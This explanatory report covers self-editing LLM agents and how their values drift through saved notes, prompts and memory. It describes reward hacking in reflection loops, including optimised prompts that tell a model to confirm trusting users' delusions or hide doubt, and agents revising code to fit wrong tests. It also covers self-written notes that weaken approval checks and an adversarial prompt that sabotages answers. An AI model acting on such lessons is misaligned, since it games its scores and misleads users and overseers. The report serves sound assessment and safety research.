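# Agents that rewrite their own prompts, notes and tools, and how far their values can change

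## What a self-editing agent can change and what stays fixed

A self-editing agent is a program, built around a large language model, that can rewrite some of the text and code steering its behaviour. It can change its instructions, notes from earlier jobs, saved procedures and sometimes its own source code, but the model stays as its developer trained it. Researchers usually call such systems self-evolving or self-improving agents. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) defines that wider class as agents that modify their parameters, context, tools or architecture in response to their own experience, with the explicit aim of performing better later.

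By late 2026 these agents are ordinary software. Hermes Agent has files that people write for it and two files of notes that it maintains itself, one on its user and one on its surroundings (Nous Research, *Which File Does What?*). OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, works from a folder that holds its persona, memory and skills (OpenClaw, *Agent workspace*). Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, takes notes from its users' corrections (Anthropic, *How Claude remembers your project*).

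An agent that edits its own prompts, notes and tools can stop repeating a mistake without anyone retraining the model. But it is also harder to test, because a month after release it may be working from several hundred lines of text that no tester saw. Whether it still refuses the same requests, or takes the same care with other people's money, depends on those lines as well as on the model.

### Model, context, scaffold and tools

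A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its weights are the numbers in that formula, often billions of them. During training, a computer measures the error in the model's output and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Each round of these changes is called a gradient update. A frozen model is one used without further gradient updates. It retains nothing from one use to the next, so anything it appears to remember comes from its context, all the text it receives before producing its next output.

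On its own, a model only outputs text. The program around it, called the scaffold, builds the context, carries out actions and stores files. It carries out actions through tools, which are functions such as a web search or a database query. The scaffold describes each tool in the context, and the model outputs a request naming a tool and its inputs. The scaffold then runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. An agent is this cycle repeated until the task ends.

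Sources use the term "scaffold" slightly differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that combines them with the model. *SIA* (2026), which presents a system that updates both weights and scaffold, defines the scaffold as the fixed part of an agent and uses "harness" as a synonym. Its scaffold includes the system prompt (text at the front of every call), the code that routes tool requests and the code that extracts a final answer. A self-editing agent can write to part of its scaffold. This report calls that part "saved state", meaning everything outside the weights that the agent can write and that the scaffold loads or runs again later.

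These distinctions matter to anyone who has tested only the model. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers to questions are a poor basis for predicting how an agent will behave, because the two settings differ in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary. Saved state adds another difference, because the same agent receives different inputs from one week to the next.

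### The update rule

Write the agent as a policy, a function that gives the probability of each action:

π_θ(action | task, s_t)

Here θ stands for the weights and s_t for the saved state after t tasks. The symbol θ carries no t because the weights never change. After each task, the saved state does:

s_(t+1) = E(s_t, trajectory, feedback)

The trajectory is the record of what the agent read and did. Feedback is any signal about how well it went, such as a test result or a customer's rating. The update rule, E, turns the trajectory and feedback into the next saved state. A self-edit is a change the agent makes to its saved state. If the task and the outside world stay the same, any lasting difference between the agent's behaviour in January and in June must come through s_t. Experiments are needed to find out how large that difference can be, because a constant θ does not determine it.

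The meaning of θ varies in the literature. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) writes the update as θ' = f(θ, τ, r), where θ covers memory, tools and workflow as well as the model, τ is the trajectory and r is the feedback.

E usually has two or three operations. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates proposing candidate edits, selecting one (or none) and committing it. The proposer is often the same frozen model with a different instruction. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn across linked tasks, records how products differ. Hermes reviews finished trajectories and then revises its memories and a folder of skills, while another system, Prime Agent, clears the conversation and revises its scaffold once it has a score.

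Some systems have a selection step that serves as an acceptance test for edits, but this test can be weak. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) compared seven such methods on six models and found selection no better than random at telling helpful edits from harmful ones, because the evaluation scores were too noisy. Chen, Feng and colleagues also argue that success on a task is evidence that an edit was useful there, but not permission to reuse it everywhere.

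### One cycle of an invented agent

A hypothetical agent answers mail for an online kitchenware shop. It has one tool to look up orders and another to issue refunds. The staff have written a policy file with two rules: refunds are available for 30 days after delivery, and a supervisor must approve any refund above 50 euros.

A customer writes that her 42-euro toaster came late and dented. The agent looks up the order, notices that the carrier's tracking page lags behind the real delivery date, and offers a full refund before she asks for one. All of this is within policy. She rates the exchange five out of five. The scaffold now calls the model again with the transcript, the rating and an instruction to record anything useful for next time, and the model adds these lines to the notes file:

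```
- Carrier tracking runs about a day behind. Ask the customer
  when the parcel arrived.
- Upset customer, offered full refund before she asked, 5/5.
  Offer a refund early when a customer is upset.
```

In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model edits a file by sending a request, such as "insert" with a file path, a line number and the new text. The operator's own application performs the write, so it can check or refuse a self-edit.

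The next morning a man writes, rather irritably, that his 45-euro coffee grinder is loud, and asks whether that is normal. The scaffold opens a new session and assembles the context:

```
[instructions]  You answer customers of a kitchenware shop.
[policy file]   Refunds are open for 30 days after delivery.
                Any refund above 50 euros needs a supervisor's
                approval.
[notes file]    - Carrier tracking runs about a day behind. Ask
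                  the customer when the parcel arrived.
                - Upset customer, offered full refund before she
                  asked, 5/5. Offer a refund early when a
                  customer is upset.
[tools]         look_up_order, issue_refund
[new message]   (the question about the grinder)
```

A customer's grinder works and he has not asked for a refund, but the agent offers him one anyway. The offer breaks no rule, and the model's weights θ are the same as the day before. If he too leaves five stars, the next self-edit will probably make the advice to offer refunds firmer.

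The agent turned a rating it had observed into an instruction, "Offer a refund early", that nobody at the shop gave. Chen, Feng and colleagues distinguish between permission to store an item and the item's authority to influence a later action. The kitchenware agent has no such distinction, because its own advice sits a few lines below the staff's rules in the same kind of text. The staff's rules are also only text. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code warns that the model treats both human-written instructions and its own notes as context, without enforcement, and tells anyone who must block an action to use code that runs before the tool does. A shop that needs to enforce the 50-euro limit should write it into the refund tool.

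Products load notes differently, and an edit may not take effect for some time. A note that Hermes saves mid-session goes to disk at once but enters the system prompt only when the next session starts. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes, so a line further down has no effect until the agent opens the file or something moves the line up.

### The inventory

An assessor starts by listing everything that can return to the agent's context or run again and answering four questions about each item.

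Who can write to a file should be judged from its actual permissions, because documentation tends to name the intended author. OpenClaw keeps its persona file in the folder where the agent's file tools work by default. Unless the operator turns on sandboxing, those tools can also reach other parts of the machine through absolute paths. By contrast, the hosted stores described in Anthropic's *Using agent memory* can be read-only, and the file system then rejects any write.

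The files an agent can edit take effect at different times. Some load in every session, others load only when the agent opens them, and a script matters when it runs. Ordinary working files can also affect what the agent does. *EvoLink-Bench* separates them from the agent's declared memory and skills, and compares a condition that wipes both with one that preserves both but disables updates. The benchmark calls the second condition "frozen", which refers to the notes rather than the weights. An agent in that condition can still find a half-finished draft from the day before and follow it.

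Ratings push an agent's edits towards whatever pleases the rater, and test results push them towards whatever passes the tests. The model edits some files using only its own judgement.

Systems differ in which old versions they keep. Anthropic's hosted stores save every change as a separate version and keep it for at least 30 days. OpenClaw recommends git, a version-control program that saves only what someone commits, so if the agent writes a line and overwrites it between two commits, git has no record of it.

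For the kitchenware agent, the completed inventory might look like this.

| Item | Who can write it | When it loads | Feedback that shapes it | Old versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy file | Staff only | Every session | Staff decisions | All, in git |
| Notes file | Agent | Every session | Customer ratings | None |
| Persona file | Staff, and the agent through its file tool | Every session | Agent's own judgement | Weekly backup |
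| Saved scripts | Agent | When a task matches | Whether the script ran without error | None |
| Draft replies | Agent | When the agent opens the folder | None | None |

The notes file deserves attention first because only the agent writes it, every session loads it, customers' moods affect it, and nobody can look up last week's version. The persona row tends to surprise people because the staff believed that only they wrote the persona.

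In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) propose six properties that a larger audit could check for every stored item: authority, scope (which users and tasks it applies to), mutability, provenance (where it came from), recoverability and actionability. Actionability ranges from passive evidence, through preference and policy, to an executable commitment. They argue that safeguards should get stricter along that range. Of the 435 works they coded, 72 dealt with authority, the fewest for any of the six properties.

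### Value-relevant change

Most self-edits are harmless. The line about carrier tracking makes the agent better informed without changing its priorities. A value-relevant change is a lasting shift in what the agent refuses, what risks it takes, or how it trades one interest against another. The refund line qualifies because it changes how the agent weighs the shop's money against a customer's mood. This definition concerns only conduct, so it applies whether or not a model has values in some deeper sense. It also doesn't assume that a change is good or bad. A shop might welcome a more generous agent, though it would presumably want to know that the agent had changed.

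It is hard to separate a new skill from a change in values when a better procedure leaves something out. Suppose an agent used to ask for the customer's postcode before refunding an order, but now saves a script that finds the order and refunds it in one step. Refunds go faster and the script never fails, but anyone with a stolen order number can now collect the money. The agent can still make the check as well as before but no longer does, so it runs a risk it used to avoid. This makes the change value-relevant, even though the script contains no statement about values. A plain loss of ability is different. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), models rewrote experts' skill documents for thirty rounds with no task or judgement to guide them, and agents using the results scored an average of 15 points lower on the SkillsBench benchmark. Those agents had become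 worse at the work, but this isn't evidence that they would refuse less often.

New information can change an agent's behaviour in the same way a change of values would. Suppose an agent must ask for approval before issuing refunds above 50 euros. Then the line "Finance raised the approval limit to 80 euros on 3 May" is added to its notes, and it begins to issue 70-euro refunds on its own. If the line is true, the agent is applying the same caution to a new fact. If a customer planted the line, the shop loses money, but the fault is still a false belief. One way to test whether the agent's values have changed is to state in the task, from a source it has reason to trust, that the limit is still 50 euros. If the agent goes back to asking for approval, it had been misinformed, but if it splits the refund into two payments of 35 euros to avoid asking, its values have changed.

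One-off errors can occur by chance because a model's outputs are partly random. The same agent with the same notes might skip the approval once in fifty runs. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, re-tested two memory-based methods over several runs and with the tasks in shuffled order. They found that evaluation is already noisy, that a self-improving loop can amplify the noise, and that the gains depend heavily on task order. A single before-and-after comparison is therefore close to worthless. The assessor has to run the same requests many times from both the old and new saved states and compare the error rates, ideally over more than one history of tasks.

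Errors that the agent writes down are an awkward case. For example, an agent might misread a date, refund a return on day 40, receive five stars and note that late returns are fine if the customer explains. The misreading happened by chance, but the change becomes value-relevant once the agent writes the note, because the note will be there in every later session. Something similar happened in a simulation by Shao, Ren and colleagues, who traced a service agent's sudden loss of safety to a well-rated refund it had given for an unreasonable request.

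### Misevolution and its four pathways

Shao, Ren and colleagues coined the word misevolution for self-improvement that goes off in an unintended direction and ends in undesirable or harmful results. No attacker is necessary, since the agent can generate the fault from routine work. They divide it by the part of the agent that changes:

- Model: the agent trains its own weights on data or tasks that it has generated.
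- Memory: it accumulates experience and consults it later, as with the refund note.
- Tool: it writes tools for reuse or takes them from outside, as with the script that skips the postcode.
- Workflow: it rearranges the steps of its work, or the way several agents divide the work between them.

Other papers still use this division, including *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026). When the model is frozen, change can come only through memory, tools and workflow, so the discussion from here on covers those three. Designers can restrict the agent further. *Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (2026) describes an agent whose workflow and context stay fixed while only its tools evolve.

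The pathways overlap in practice. A skill can be saved as written advice, which works much like a memory, or as code, which makes it a tool. An agent that edits its own program can change its tools and workflow at the same time. Misevolution also includes changes that don't involve the agent's values. Shao, Ren and colleagues include tools with security holes that the agent failed to notice, and an agent can write such a tool through lack of skill, without any change in its priorities.

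## Reflection loops that write lessons into the next prompt

The simplest self-editing agent saves only a few sentences about its own mistakes. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes one designed to let a model learn from trial and error without expensive further training. When an attempt fails, the model writes a short critique of what went wrong, and the scaffold adds it to the context for the next attempt. Later systems kept this cycle but turned the critiques into standing instructions that apply to every task afterwards.

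### Reflexion

A Reflexion agent has three parts. The actor is the model that attempts the task. The evaluator scores the attempt, and can be another model, a set of software tests or a hand-written rule. The self-reflection model uses the trajectory and the score to write the critique.

```
memory = []
loop:
    trajectory = actor(task, memory)
    score      = evaluator(trajectory)
    if score means success, or no attempts are left: stop
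    critique   = self_reflection(trajectory, score, memory)
    add critique to memory
    if memory holds more than N critiques: delete the oldest
    reset the task
```

The memory usually held one to three critiques, because the models of 2023 had short contexts. This memory is the agent's saved state, and the update rule adds a new critique and deletes the oldest. There is no acceptance test, so the actor reads every critique, true or false, but newer critiques soon replace a false one.

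One example comes from AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Told to examine a mug with a desk lamp, the agent carried the mug to the wrong desk and tried twice to switch on a lamp that was not there. It noted in its critique that the lamp was on desk 1, and its second attempt succeeded. Over twelve rounds, the Reflexion agent completed 130 of the 134 AlfWorld tasks. The same agent without critiques could also retry tasks, but it stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round.

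On HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the ablations are still useful because they show where the gain came from. In these tests, Shinn and colleagues removed one part of Reflexion at a time and ran GPT-4 on 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into the language Rust.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
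| GPT-4 alone | 60% |
| Critiques, but no tests | 52% |
| Tests, but no critiques | 60% |
| Tests and critiques | 68% |

Without tests, the agent could not tell whether its program already worked, so it kept editing and broke correct programs. With tests but no critiques, it found errors but failed to fix them. Eight percentage points is only four problems here, which is weak evidence given how noisy these evaluations are, but other results in the paper support the same conclusion. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77%, below GPT-4's 80%, because the tests the agent wrote for itself were too lenient. Programs that passed its tests were wrong 16% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

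The loop also needs a model that can diagnose its own failures. A weak open model, starchat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent was neither improving nor writing useful critiques.

Developers still use the design. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) includes a Reflexion agent that keeps at most three critiques and drops the oldest first.

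### From single lessons to a growing playbook

Reflexion's critiques help an agent retry a task it has just failed. In practice, an agent rarely gets the same task twice, so later systems save lessons meant to apply across tasks. One of them, Dynamic Cheatsheet, has the model update a memory of strategies and code snippets as it works.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated applications such as email. After 60 steps the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the memory as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the model reached with no memory at all. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse, and argue that it is a risk for any method in which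 a model rewrites its whole accumulated text at every step. Their example concerns lost skill, but a rewrite that removes 99% of the text can also remove an instruction such as "ask before deleting a shared file".

Their own system, ACE, avoids full rewrites. It stores the playbook as separate bullets, each with an identifier and two counters, one for how often the bullet helped and one for how often it did harm. A cycle runs like this:

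1. The generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context, and marks which bullets were useful or misleading.
2. The reflector examines the attempt and extracts lessons from its successes and errors, over several rounds if necessary.
3. The curator turns the lessons into a small set of new or changed bullets.
4. Ordinary code, with no model involved, merges those bullets into the playbook. It adds new ones at the end and updates old ones in place.
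5. From time to time, the program compares bullets by meaning and removes near-duplicates.

The main experiments used one frozen model, DeepSeek-V3.1, for all three roles, so the gains did not come from a stronger teacher. ACE beat the methods it was compared with by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones. It also worked without correct answers to learn from, using only signals such as whether the agent's code ran.

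Keeping every bullet has a drawback that these benchmarks do not measure. In Reflexion a bad lesson drops out after a few more failures, but in ACE it stays until the harm counter or a later edit removes it. The generator that followed the lesson also supplies the marks for that counter, so if a bullet leads to high scores for a bad reason, the generator will probably mark it as helpful.

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets an agent revise the procedure that builds the playbook, so the update rule E from the previous section changes too. The system reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer trial runs, and its contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens. An assessor can read the instructions for ACE's reflector and curator once and expect them to stay the same, but has to reread this system's instructions after each revision, along with a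 playbook that may be as long as a novel.

### GEPA's search for a better prompt

Neither Reflexion nor ACE tests a lesson before adopting it. GEPA does, by treating the whole prompt as something to search for. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a loop that needs a set of training tasks, a scoring function and a fixed budget of runs:

1. Put the starting prompt in a pool and score it on a set of validation tasks.
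2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a small batch of training tasks. Keep the trajectories, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
3. Give all this to a model and ask it to work out which instructions helped or hurt, and to write a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same small batch. Discard it unless its average score is higher.
5. Score a surviving prompt on the validation tasks and add it to the pool.
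6. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the best average validation score.

In step 2, GEPA finds the prompts with the top score on at least one validation task, discards any that another prompt matches or beats on every task, and picks one of the rest at random. A prompt that leads on more tasks is proportionally more likely to be picked. On four benchmarks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always revising the current best prompt raised it by 6.1. The greedy version tended to find one good idea and then use the rest of its budget refining it.

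The prompts grow much longer. For one part of a question-answering system, GEPA started with a single line that named the inputs and the output, and ended with a page of instructions that included a list of lessons. According to one lesson, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the next search should name the region.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that updates the weights. Across six benchmarks, the small open model Qwen3 8B averaged 45.2 with its starting prompts, 48.9 after GRPO and 54.9 with GEPA's prompts. GRPO used 24,000 runs per benchmark, and GEPA used about 3,900 on average. GRPO scored higher on competition mathematics, 38 to 32. On PUPA, a benchmark that tests whether a system can delegate work while protecting private data, GEPA's prompts raised the score from 80.8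 to 91.9. If part of that gain came from leaking less, then the new prompts made the model more careful with other people's information without changing its weights.

*RLPE* (2026) had models revise their own prompts using fresh records of how those prompts performed, but the gains were limited.

GEPA's acceptance test also checks only the score, which is subject to the noise described in the previous section because the batches are small. More runs would average out the noise, but they would not correct a fault in the scoring function, which favours the same bad revisions every time.

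### In-context reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. Researchers first studied it in training, where gradient updates build the habit into the weights. In-context reward hacking happens without gradient updates, when a model revises its outputs or strategy in response to feedback and finds ways to score well that its users did not want.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a precise sign of it. Let R be the value of an output to the people who asked for it, and R̂ the score that the loop uses. Write J and Ĵ for the averages of R and R̂ over many tasks, and π_t for the agent's policy after t edits. Optimisation has gone too far when

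Ĵ(π_(t+1)) > Ĵ(π_t) while J(π_(t+1)) < J(π_t)

This means the score goes up while the work gets worse. The damage comes from errors that favour some outputs over others, because the loop will move towards whatever the score overrates. If R̂ is always R plus the same constant, the error does no harm because R̂ still ranks every output correctly.

The first demonstrations date from 2024, when Pan and colleagues published *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* and *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. Wahi credits these papers with showing that a model can exploit a reward without any change to its weights. Later that year, McKee-Reid and colleagues reported in *Honesty to Subterfuge* that reinforcement learning entirely in context can make honest models hack their reward.

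Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models with faulty feedback in *COBALT*, a paper mainly about training models to write code over several rounds. For the hacking test, they took 184 programming problems, each with a few visible tests, and swapped the expected outputs of two of those tests, making both wrong. A model wrote a program, saw one test that the program failed, and revised, up to eight times. Hidden tests, all correct, measured whether the program worked.

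All six models tested got worse as they revised, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For most, the largest drop came at the first revision. GPT-5 swung back and forth, changing its program to fit a wrong test in one round and often undoing the change when a correct test appeared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, though it kept improving on the original problems, which had correct tests. It changed its program to fit a wrong test on 57 of the problems, compared with 30 for GPT-5. For most of the models, the most common failure was semantic drift, in which the revised program solved a different problem from the one described, and it made up 40% to 70% of cases. Crude cheating, such as hard-coding the wrong answer, was rarer.

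"Hacking" may be too strong a word for some of these revisions, since nobody told the models that a test was wrong. A programmer might well trust a test that contradicts the description, and many of the revisions look like the same mistake. The distinction matters less for an agent that saves lessons, because either way it would save a misreading of what the problem's author intended.

The number of hacked revisions depends heavily on the underlying model. Qwen3 8B produced 229 before reinforcement learning on code and 855 after it. When Chen, Chen and colleagues added examples with wrong tests to the training, the count fell to 85. Both trained versions ran in the same loop with their weights frozen, so an operator who changes the model but keeps the loop needs to test again.

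In these experiments the damage was limited to one problem because nothing carried over to the next. But Wahi points out that a misleading instruction in a persistent, shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers. He describes a production system that looked for defects and explained its findings to a judge model. One edit to the prompt raised the judge's approval rate for these explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit had copied vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. In a separate incident, corrupted labels led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules.

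### Lessons about the task and lessons about success

Suppose an office agent that answers questions from company files writes two notes after a week's work:

```
- The supplier contracts are in folder B.
- Users rate quick answers higher.
```

The note about folder B is a lesson about the task. If it is wrong, the agent opens the folder, finds no contracts and does badly, and the next critique will probably correct the note. Here, the loop's feedback is aligned with the users' interests.

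The note about quick answers is a lesson about what counts as success, and it may be true. If the agent acts on it by no longer checking figures against a second document, answers arrive sooner and ratings rise, but a few more figures are wrong. Most users won't notice a wrong figure when they rate the answer, so the feedback confirms the note. The agent now gives up accuracy for speed, which is a value-relevant change, and it does so on every question because the note doesn't mention a particular task. The well-rated refund in the previous section had the same effect on a service agent.

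Operators want agents to keep some lessons about what makes a good answer, such as "The finance team wants figures in euros" when somebody on that team has said so. The risk comes from standards that the agent infers from its own scores.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) shows the lessons that a reflection loop writes when the score is badly wrong. Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA with deliberately flawed scoring in three settings, using Qwen3-30B-A3B to do the tasks and stronger models to revise its prompt.

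- In a multiple-choice quiz, half the questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the score rewarded the hinted answer.
- In a chat setting, simulated users asked about delusional ideas. If a user's history showed blind trust in AI, the score rewarded agreement. For sceptical users it rewarded sensible advice.
- In a word puzzle, the model had to list possible faults in its own answer. The grader read the list and tended to mark the answer down, so hiding faults paid.

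The prompts that scored best openly described the trick. One quiz prompt described the model as an engine for a reward signal that "prioritizes consistency over accuracy". The leading chat prompt divided users into believers and sceptics, and instructed the model to confirm the believers' ideas and never debunk them. The model agreed with trusting users' delusions 92% of the time under that prompt. The prompt scored 0.83 out of 1 on the flawed measure and 0.46 on a sound one. The puzzle prompt included the instruction "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer."

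Biddulph and Carroll then had another model look for the hack in the prompts. Among agents that hacked often, that model found the hack more reliably in GEPA's prompts than in the written reasoning of models that had learned the same hack through reinforcement learning, which is an advantage of keeping lessons in text.

In most of the runs, however, Biddulph and Carroll told the revising model to look for reward hacks, because the models seemed reluctant to propose them. Without that instruction, GEPA still found the quiz hack readily, but only one run in each of the chat and puzzle settings reached a hacking rate above 60%. These two results are reassuring about how often a well-behaved model will write such a rule unprompted. But the hacks in that puzzle run were also harder to detect from the prompt. The monitor caught 32% of them, compared with 93% in runs with the instruction.

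### What to inspect

An assessor should examine the score first, because it determines which lessons survive. They should find out what the evaluator cannot detect, such as an unchecked figure, and whether the agent writes any of its own tests, as it did on MBPP. The instruction given to the reflecting model also matters. Biddulph and Carroll's basic version includes the line "Actively check whether the existing instructions are actually rewarded" and tells the model to change any that are not, so the model could delete a safety rule that never earns a point.

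The next thing to review is the notes themselves, read as a series of changes because the latest version doesn't show what was deleted. The cases above suggest what to look for.

| Sign in the notes | Where it has occurred | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of scores, graders or ratings | Quiz prompts in Biddulph and Carroll | Whether a person set this standard or the agent inferred it |
| A rule that overrides facts or the user's request | The same quiz prompts | What the agent does when the rule and the request conflict |
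| Different treatment for trusting and sceptical users | Chat prompt in Biddulph and Carroll | The same question from both kinds of user |
| A ban on doubt or self-criticism | Puzzle prompt in Biddulph and Carroll | Whether the agent still reports known faults |
| New wording but no new method | The judge's vocabulary in Wahi | A measure of quality that the loop does not use |
| A new reading of the task after a failed test | Not saved, but semantic drift in Chen, Chen and colleagues resembles it | Whether the test was correct |
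| Sudden shrinkage, or a missing rule | Context collapse in Zhang and colleagues; lost compliance rules in Wahi | The last version before the change |

Anyone checking an agent's notes for bad instructions needs to know the agent's task. Biddulph and Carroll asked a model to remove the hacking instructions from optimised prompts. The hacking rate in the word puzzle fell from 47% to 25% when they described the specific hack to the model, but was still 43% when they gave it only a general definition of hacking. With only the general definition, the model left in lines such as "Do NOT include critique", which look like harmless formatting to a reader who doesn't know that every user asks for a critique.

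In long notes, a bad line can be hard to spot among dozens of useless ones. Biddulph and Carroll also used a model to propose cuts, and tested each shortened prompt on the tasks. They could remove more than half the text while keeping at least 95% of the score, and the hacking instructions were still visible in the shortened prompts. Shortening a copy of the notes this way before a review would save the reader time, but it requires a set of tasks to score against.

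Reading a prompt will miss some failures, because the prompt need not mention a bad habit that the model already has. In an early version of the word puzzle, Qwen3-30B-A3B hardly ever criticised itself under any prompt, so the optimised prompts contained no instruction to stop. Text that looks harmless can also cause failures. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective and had it search for additions that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt mentioned that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. No reviewer would have removed the line about honey, and only running the prompt revealed the fault. The model's success rate fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it began to end its responses with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of the answer.

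## Memory and self-descriptions that the agent edits

Reflexion, ACE and GEPA save text at fixed points in a loop, and most of that text is about how to do tasks. Other agents can edit their memory at any time in a conversation. They store facts about the user, the user's preferences and often a description of the agent itself, so one edit can change the agent's priorities as well as its information.

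### MemGPT

In *MemGPT*, Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023) wanted a model to hold conversations longer than its context. At the time, GPT-4 could read about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 140 short messages. They borrowed a technique from operating systems, which let a program use more memory than the machine has by moving data between fast memory and the disk. MemGPT treats the context as the fast memory and external databases as the disk.

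The context has three parts:

```
[system instructions]  How the memory works and which functions
                       the model can call. Read-only.
[working context]      Key facts about the user, and the persona
                       the agent has adopted. The model can edit it.
[message queue]        A summary of older messages, followed by
                       the recent ones in full.
```

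Outside the context, recall storage keeps every message, and archival storage holds notes and documents of any length. A conversation then runs like this:

1. A message arrives. The scaffold adds it to the queue and saves a copy in recall storage.
2. The scaffold sends the whole context to the model.
3. The model outputs a function call. It can send a reply, add a line to the working context, replace a line there, or search the outside storage.
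4. The scaffold checks that the call is well formed, runs it, and puts the result or the error message into the context.
5. If the model attached a certain flag to the call, the scaffold runs the model again at once, so it can make several edits before it answers. Otherwise the model waits for the next message or timer.
6. When the context is about 70% full, the scaffold inserts a warning. The model can now move anything important from the queue into the working context or archival storage.
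7. When the context is full, the scaffold removes enough old messages to free about half of it. It replaces the summary at the front of the queue with a new one, made from the old summary and the removed messages.

The agent edits its memory with functions such as `core_memory_append`, according to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026). To replace text, it specifies the section, the old text and the new text. In an example from the online lesson *Programming agent memory*, the model replaces the user's name, Sarah, with Bob.

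Step 4 checks only the form of the call. MemGPT has no acceptance test, so nothing stops a false statement from entering the working context. The working context also holds the persona, so the function that corrects a user's name can also rewrite the agent's description of itself. Packer and colleagues intended this flexibility, writing that the model could modify its context to reflect its "evolving understanding of its current objectives and responsibilities".

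Facts the model fails to save can matter too. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* uses the term "memory blindness" for an agent that has archived a critical fact and has nothing left in its context to suggest that the fact exists. If the fact was a spending limit, the agent will overspend without having changed any rule.

### Letta's memory blocks and background rewriting

MemGPT grew into Letta, a platform for building agents, as *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) records. Letta divides the editable part of the context into memory blocks. Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* describes each block as a label, a description, a value and a size limit. The scaffold puts the blocks at the front of the agent's prompt, so the model reads them on every call. For a bakery owner's assistant, two blocks might look like this:

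```
<persona>
  description: how you behave and respond
  limit: 5000 characters
  value: I am a patient assistant. I check with Nadia before
         I spend money.
</persona>
<human>
  description: key facts about the person you are talking to
  limit: 5000 characters
  value: Nadia runs a bakery. She prefers short answers.
</human>
```

Blocks are writable by default. One call could change "before I spend money" to "before I make large purchases", and from the next message the assistant would buy flour without asking. The operator can prevent that edit by setting `read_only` to true, which Letta suggests for material such as company policies. It would make sense to put the persona's tone in a writable block and its spending rule in a read-only one. This protects the rule's wording, but the agent could still write "Nadia dislikes being asked about small orders" in the writable block.

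The description also needs protection. The model uses it to decide what belongs in the block, so it is in effect part of the update rule.

When several agents share a memory block, an edit by one changes the context of all the others. Letta's *Shared memory* lists three editing tools: `memory_insert` adds text, `memory_replace` changes a passage, and `memory_rethink` rewrites the whole block. If two agents rewrite a shared block at the same time, the later version overwrites the earlier one. A safety rule that one agent has just added can disappear this way without any agent deciding to delete it.

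By 2026 Letta had moved its agents' memory to a folder of files under git, a system that Letta's *Memory & dreaming* calls MemFS. An assessor can see every committed edit and its date, which was not possible with the older memory blocks. An agent writes the message explaining each commit, so the assessor should read the changed lines rather than rely on the message. Letta leaves backups to the user when an agent's memory is kept only on the user's machine.

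As well as the agent that talks to the user, Letta now runs "dreaming" agents in the background, which read recent conversations and rewrite the memory. According to Letta, the operator can switch them off, or have one start after a set number of user messages or whenever the scaffold condenses a long conversation. Letta recommends the last setting. The background agent works on a separate copy of the files and merges its changes automatically. Letta's *Context repositories* describes another process that tidies a memory after long use. The process backs up the folder, then splits large files, merges duplicates and arranges the result into 15 to 25 files.

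These processes complicate testing. Nadia's assistant may pass a safety test at noon and be working from different notes by two o'clock, after a rewrite that neither she nor the assistant started. Letta's `/doctor` command is for memories that have drifted or grown too large. It audits where notes are, whether they repeat each other and how much of the prompt they fill, so a well-organized memory can pass even if a spending rule in it has changed. A test result is reliable only for the memory the agent had at the time, so the operator has to record which commit the agent was using and test again after a background rewrite.

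### How summaries change a preference

Repeated summarising can alter a preference even if every rewrite looks reasonable. Suppose a user tells an assistant to ask before booking anything over 200 euros, except for trains to her mother's, which it can simply book. Over the following months the assistant condenses its notes:

```
March    Ask before booking anything over 200 euros. Trains to
         her mother's: book without asking.
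May      Wants a say in big purchases. Book trains without asking.
August   Book travel without asking.
```

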